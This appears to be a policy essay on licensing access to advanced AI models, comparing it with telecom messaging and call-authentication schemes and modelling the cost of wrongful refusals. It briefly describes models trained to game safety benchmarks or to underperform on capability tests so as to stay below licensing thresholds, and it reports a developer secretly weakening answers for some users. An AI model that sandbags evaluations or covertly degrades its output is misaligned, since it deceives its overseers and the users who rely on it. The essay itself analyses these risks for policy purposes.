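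Restricting strong models still has some value, although Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that it has become pointless. Six months gave the companies in Project Glasswing time to find a great many flaws in their own software, and the restricted models keep improving too. But a check protects the public from any particular capability only until a downloadable model acquires it. The delay helps if defenders use it, but much less if their customers take a year to install the fixes.

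A license to release weights would deal with the problem at its source, but the leading downloadable models are Chinese. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models. An American license that stopped Ergo's release would deny abusers a model they could already replace with a better Chinese one. Such a license would make more sense if China adopted it too, or if an American developer were about to release a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

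### Errors that nobody counts

TRAI could see that complaints had moved to unregistered senders because it counted those complaints separately. American carriers are not required to do this, and TCR publishes no failure rates.

Unlike senders of texts, AI users usually know when a developer has refused them. They lose this advantage when a developer secretly weakens its answers, as Anthropic did for some users of Fable 5. Even when refusals are visible, the public won't know the error rate unless someone collects the refusals, decides which were mistakes and publishes the result. Developers have voluntarily released a few figures, but each used its own definitions, so nobody can compare them.

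### Licensing a product that keeps changing

An Indian carrier can compare each text with a registered template, but no such template exists for a general-purpose model. Several of Guha and colleagues' objections to government licensing are based on this difference. Regulators design crash tests to imitate common accidents, but nobody knows all the uses of a new AI model when its developer finishes it. Users can also make a model more capable after approval by training it further, connecting it to other software or finding better prompts. A licensor would have to decide which of the developer's own updates require a new application.

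Developers may also game the tests. They could train a model to pass a safety benchmark, or make it fail a capability benchmark so that it stays below the licensing threshold. Nvidia did something comparable when it designed slower chips for China that fell just under the limit set by American export controls.

These difficulties can sometimes be overcome. Guha and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and that it was exploring ways to approve plans for future updates in advance. But a device that reads X-rays does one task, which makes it much easier to test than a chatbot. Licensing could also be too slow. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. At that pace, downloadable models could match a frontier model before it was licensed.

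Licensing the developer instead of each model would avoid many of these decisions. In the call-signing scheme, a phone company similarly obtains one token and then signs millions of calls. The drawback is that a developer's license would reveal little about its latest model, just as a token reveals little about whether any particular call is honest.

### Differences in harm, visibility and choice

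One scam text rarely does much damage, but one person with a capable model might shut down a hospital's computers or, in the worst case, help to cause an epidemic. This danger favours much stricter checks than carriers use. It also makes wrongful refusals more harmful, because some of the people refused are working to prevent those same attacks.

Developers can see more than registrars can. TCR holds a description and some sample messages, while a developer sees every request and every answer. A developer can therefore admit people on modest evidence and watch what they do. Anthropic's reported success against copying in October 2026 came from this kind of monitoring and from limits on what every customer received. This access strengthens the case for developers to police their own services, though monitoring takes away some of users' privacy. It does little to strengthen the case for a joint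 licensing body, which would not see its members' traffic unless they handed it over. Sharing that traffic would show their customers' work to a body that their rivals help to run.

AI users also have more choice than senders of texts, since a programmer whom one developer refuses can try another. This reduces both the harm of a mistaken refusal and the benefit of a justified one. A shared license would remove that choice, particularly if its sponsors were large enough to make the industry adopt it and kept their competitors out of the decisions. Carriers already have that much power over business texts. The Standards Authority would gain it if Congress, cloud companies or large customers began to require its certificate.

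### Illustration: one million applicants

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people apply to use a capable model and 1,000 of them intend to abuse it. A check that catches 90 percent of the abusers and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the other applicants would stop 900 abusers and 9,990 legitimate users. About 92 percent of the people it refused would be legitimate users.

If each wrongful refusal costs $500 in lost work, and each application costs $5 in staff time and the applicant's trouble, the scheme costs about $10 million. It breaks even if each abuser it stops would otherwise have done about $11,100 of harm. The table shows the net benefit at three levels of harm, and how it changes if some refused abusers do the same damage with a downloadable model.

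| Harm per abuser | No abusers move | Half move | Nine in ten move |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$9.1 million | −$9.5 million | −$9.9 million |
| $20,000 | $8.0 million | −$1.0 million | −$8.2 million |
| $1 million | $890 million | $440 million | $80 million |

For minor abuse, the check does more harm than good whether or not abusers move elsewhere. For moderate abuse, its value depends on how many would move, which nobody has measured well for AI. For severe abuse, the check is worth having even if most abusers get around it. This supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's practice of checking people more closely for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary use.

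Two changes to the assumptions would matter a great deal. If the people wrongly refused were mostly security researchers, and each refusal cost $50,000 because a flaw stayed open, the break-even harm would rise to about $560,000 per abuser. If each of the 100 abusers the check misses did $10 million of damage, the total would be $1 billion, so a developer facing such people would need to monitor users after admission or withhold the capability. The missed abusers are also likely to be the most skilled.

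The calculation doesn't apply to licenses for developers. With 20 applicants a year and a 1 percent error rate, a licensing body would wrongly refuse one developer every five years on average. But that developer might lose its whole business, so careful hearings matter more than a low error rate.

### Conditions for an acceptable scheme

An AI licensing system should allow appeals to an outside body, with a deadline for the decision. NARAL, which had been refused a short code, got one because a newspaper reported the refusal. A phone company that loses its token can appeal to the FCC, but the agency has 180 days to decide, which is longer than Raschka's estimate of the best closed models' lead over open ones. An AI developer would need an answer within weeks. Applicants who are refused a license should also be able to appeal, which India's system does not allow.

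**Published error rates.** India's separate complaint counts are a good start, but they measure only abuse. A licensing body should also have outsiders recheck a random sample of its refusals and publish the share that were wrong, with separate figures for small firms, foreign applicants and security researchers. The clinical-trial register shows that a duty to publish needs a penalty that someone will actually impose.

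**Scaled fees.** The token fee would be much fairer without its $450 minimum. Without it, a company with $1 million in counted revenue would pay $27 at the 2026 rate. Even if all of the roughly 2,200 token holders now pay the minimum, dropping it would cost the scheme less than $1 million a year. In AI licensing, large developers could also pay for small developers' testing.

The token scheme has one rule worth copying. Its administrator may use a company's revenue figures only to set that company's fee and may not share them with ATIS or its members (ATIS, 2025). A company can avoid disclosing the figures by agreeing to pay the maximum fee. An AI licensor would see far more sensitive material, including unreleased models, so its members' staff should have no access to a competitor's file. AI licensing should also avoid an arrangement like Kaleyra's ownership of TCR.

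**Removal by an independent body.** In August 2025 the FCC removed 1,203 phone companies from its database in one action, according to ATIS's *FCC Announcements* (2025). Removed companies need the FCC's express approval to return, according to an FCC release. No industry board in the messaging cases has done anything comparable on its own initiative.

Removal by a public agency can be slow, though. The FCC's *Final Determination Order* (2026) describes how the agency sent a company called SK Teleco a notice of suspected illegal traffic on 2 December 2025, issued an initial order on 20 April 2026, and only later told other phone companies to stop accepting the company's calls. An AI regulator would need the power to suspend a license at once when a model was causing serious harm, with a prompt hearing afterwards.

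TRAI ran its template check without blocking any texts, but only after its first attempt had blocked texts containing people's passwords. An AI licensing body could run a new test for a month before enforcing it and record which models it would have refused. It should skip this step only when the danger is too urgent to wait.

Researchers learned more about illegal calls from unused phone lines than from the industry's own statistics. *Robocalls* (2026), a paper on spam and fraud in international phone calls, mentions a 2004 study that used a decoy partly to deceive hackers. Decoy computers could extend the method to AI by recording how often attackers try to break in and how sophisticated they are. The decoys would count attacks from licensed and unlicensed attackers alike, so they could detect displacement that a developer's own figures would miss.

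Investigators would need several kinds of decoy. Prasad and colleagues found that their two sets of phone lines received nearly the same share of calls with signatures, about 80 percent in May 2024, but only about 3 percent of the numbers that called one set also called the other. Decoys are therefore better for measuring trends than for catching individual abusers. Researchers should also apply for access themselves, some with genuine credentials and some with false ones, and count how many of each the scheme lets in. Someone other than the licensed companies should pay for this work and own the results.
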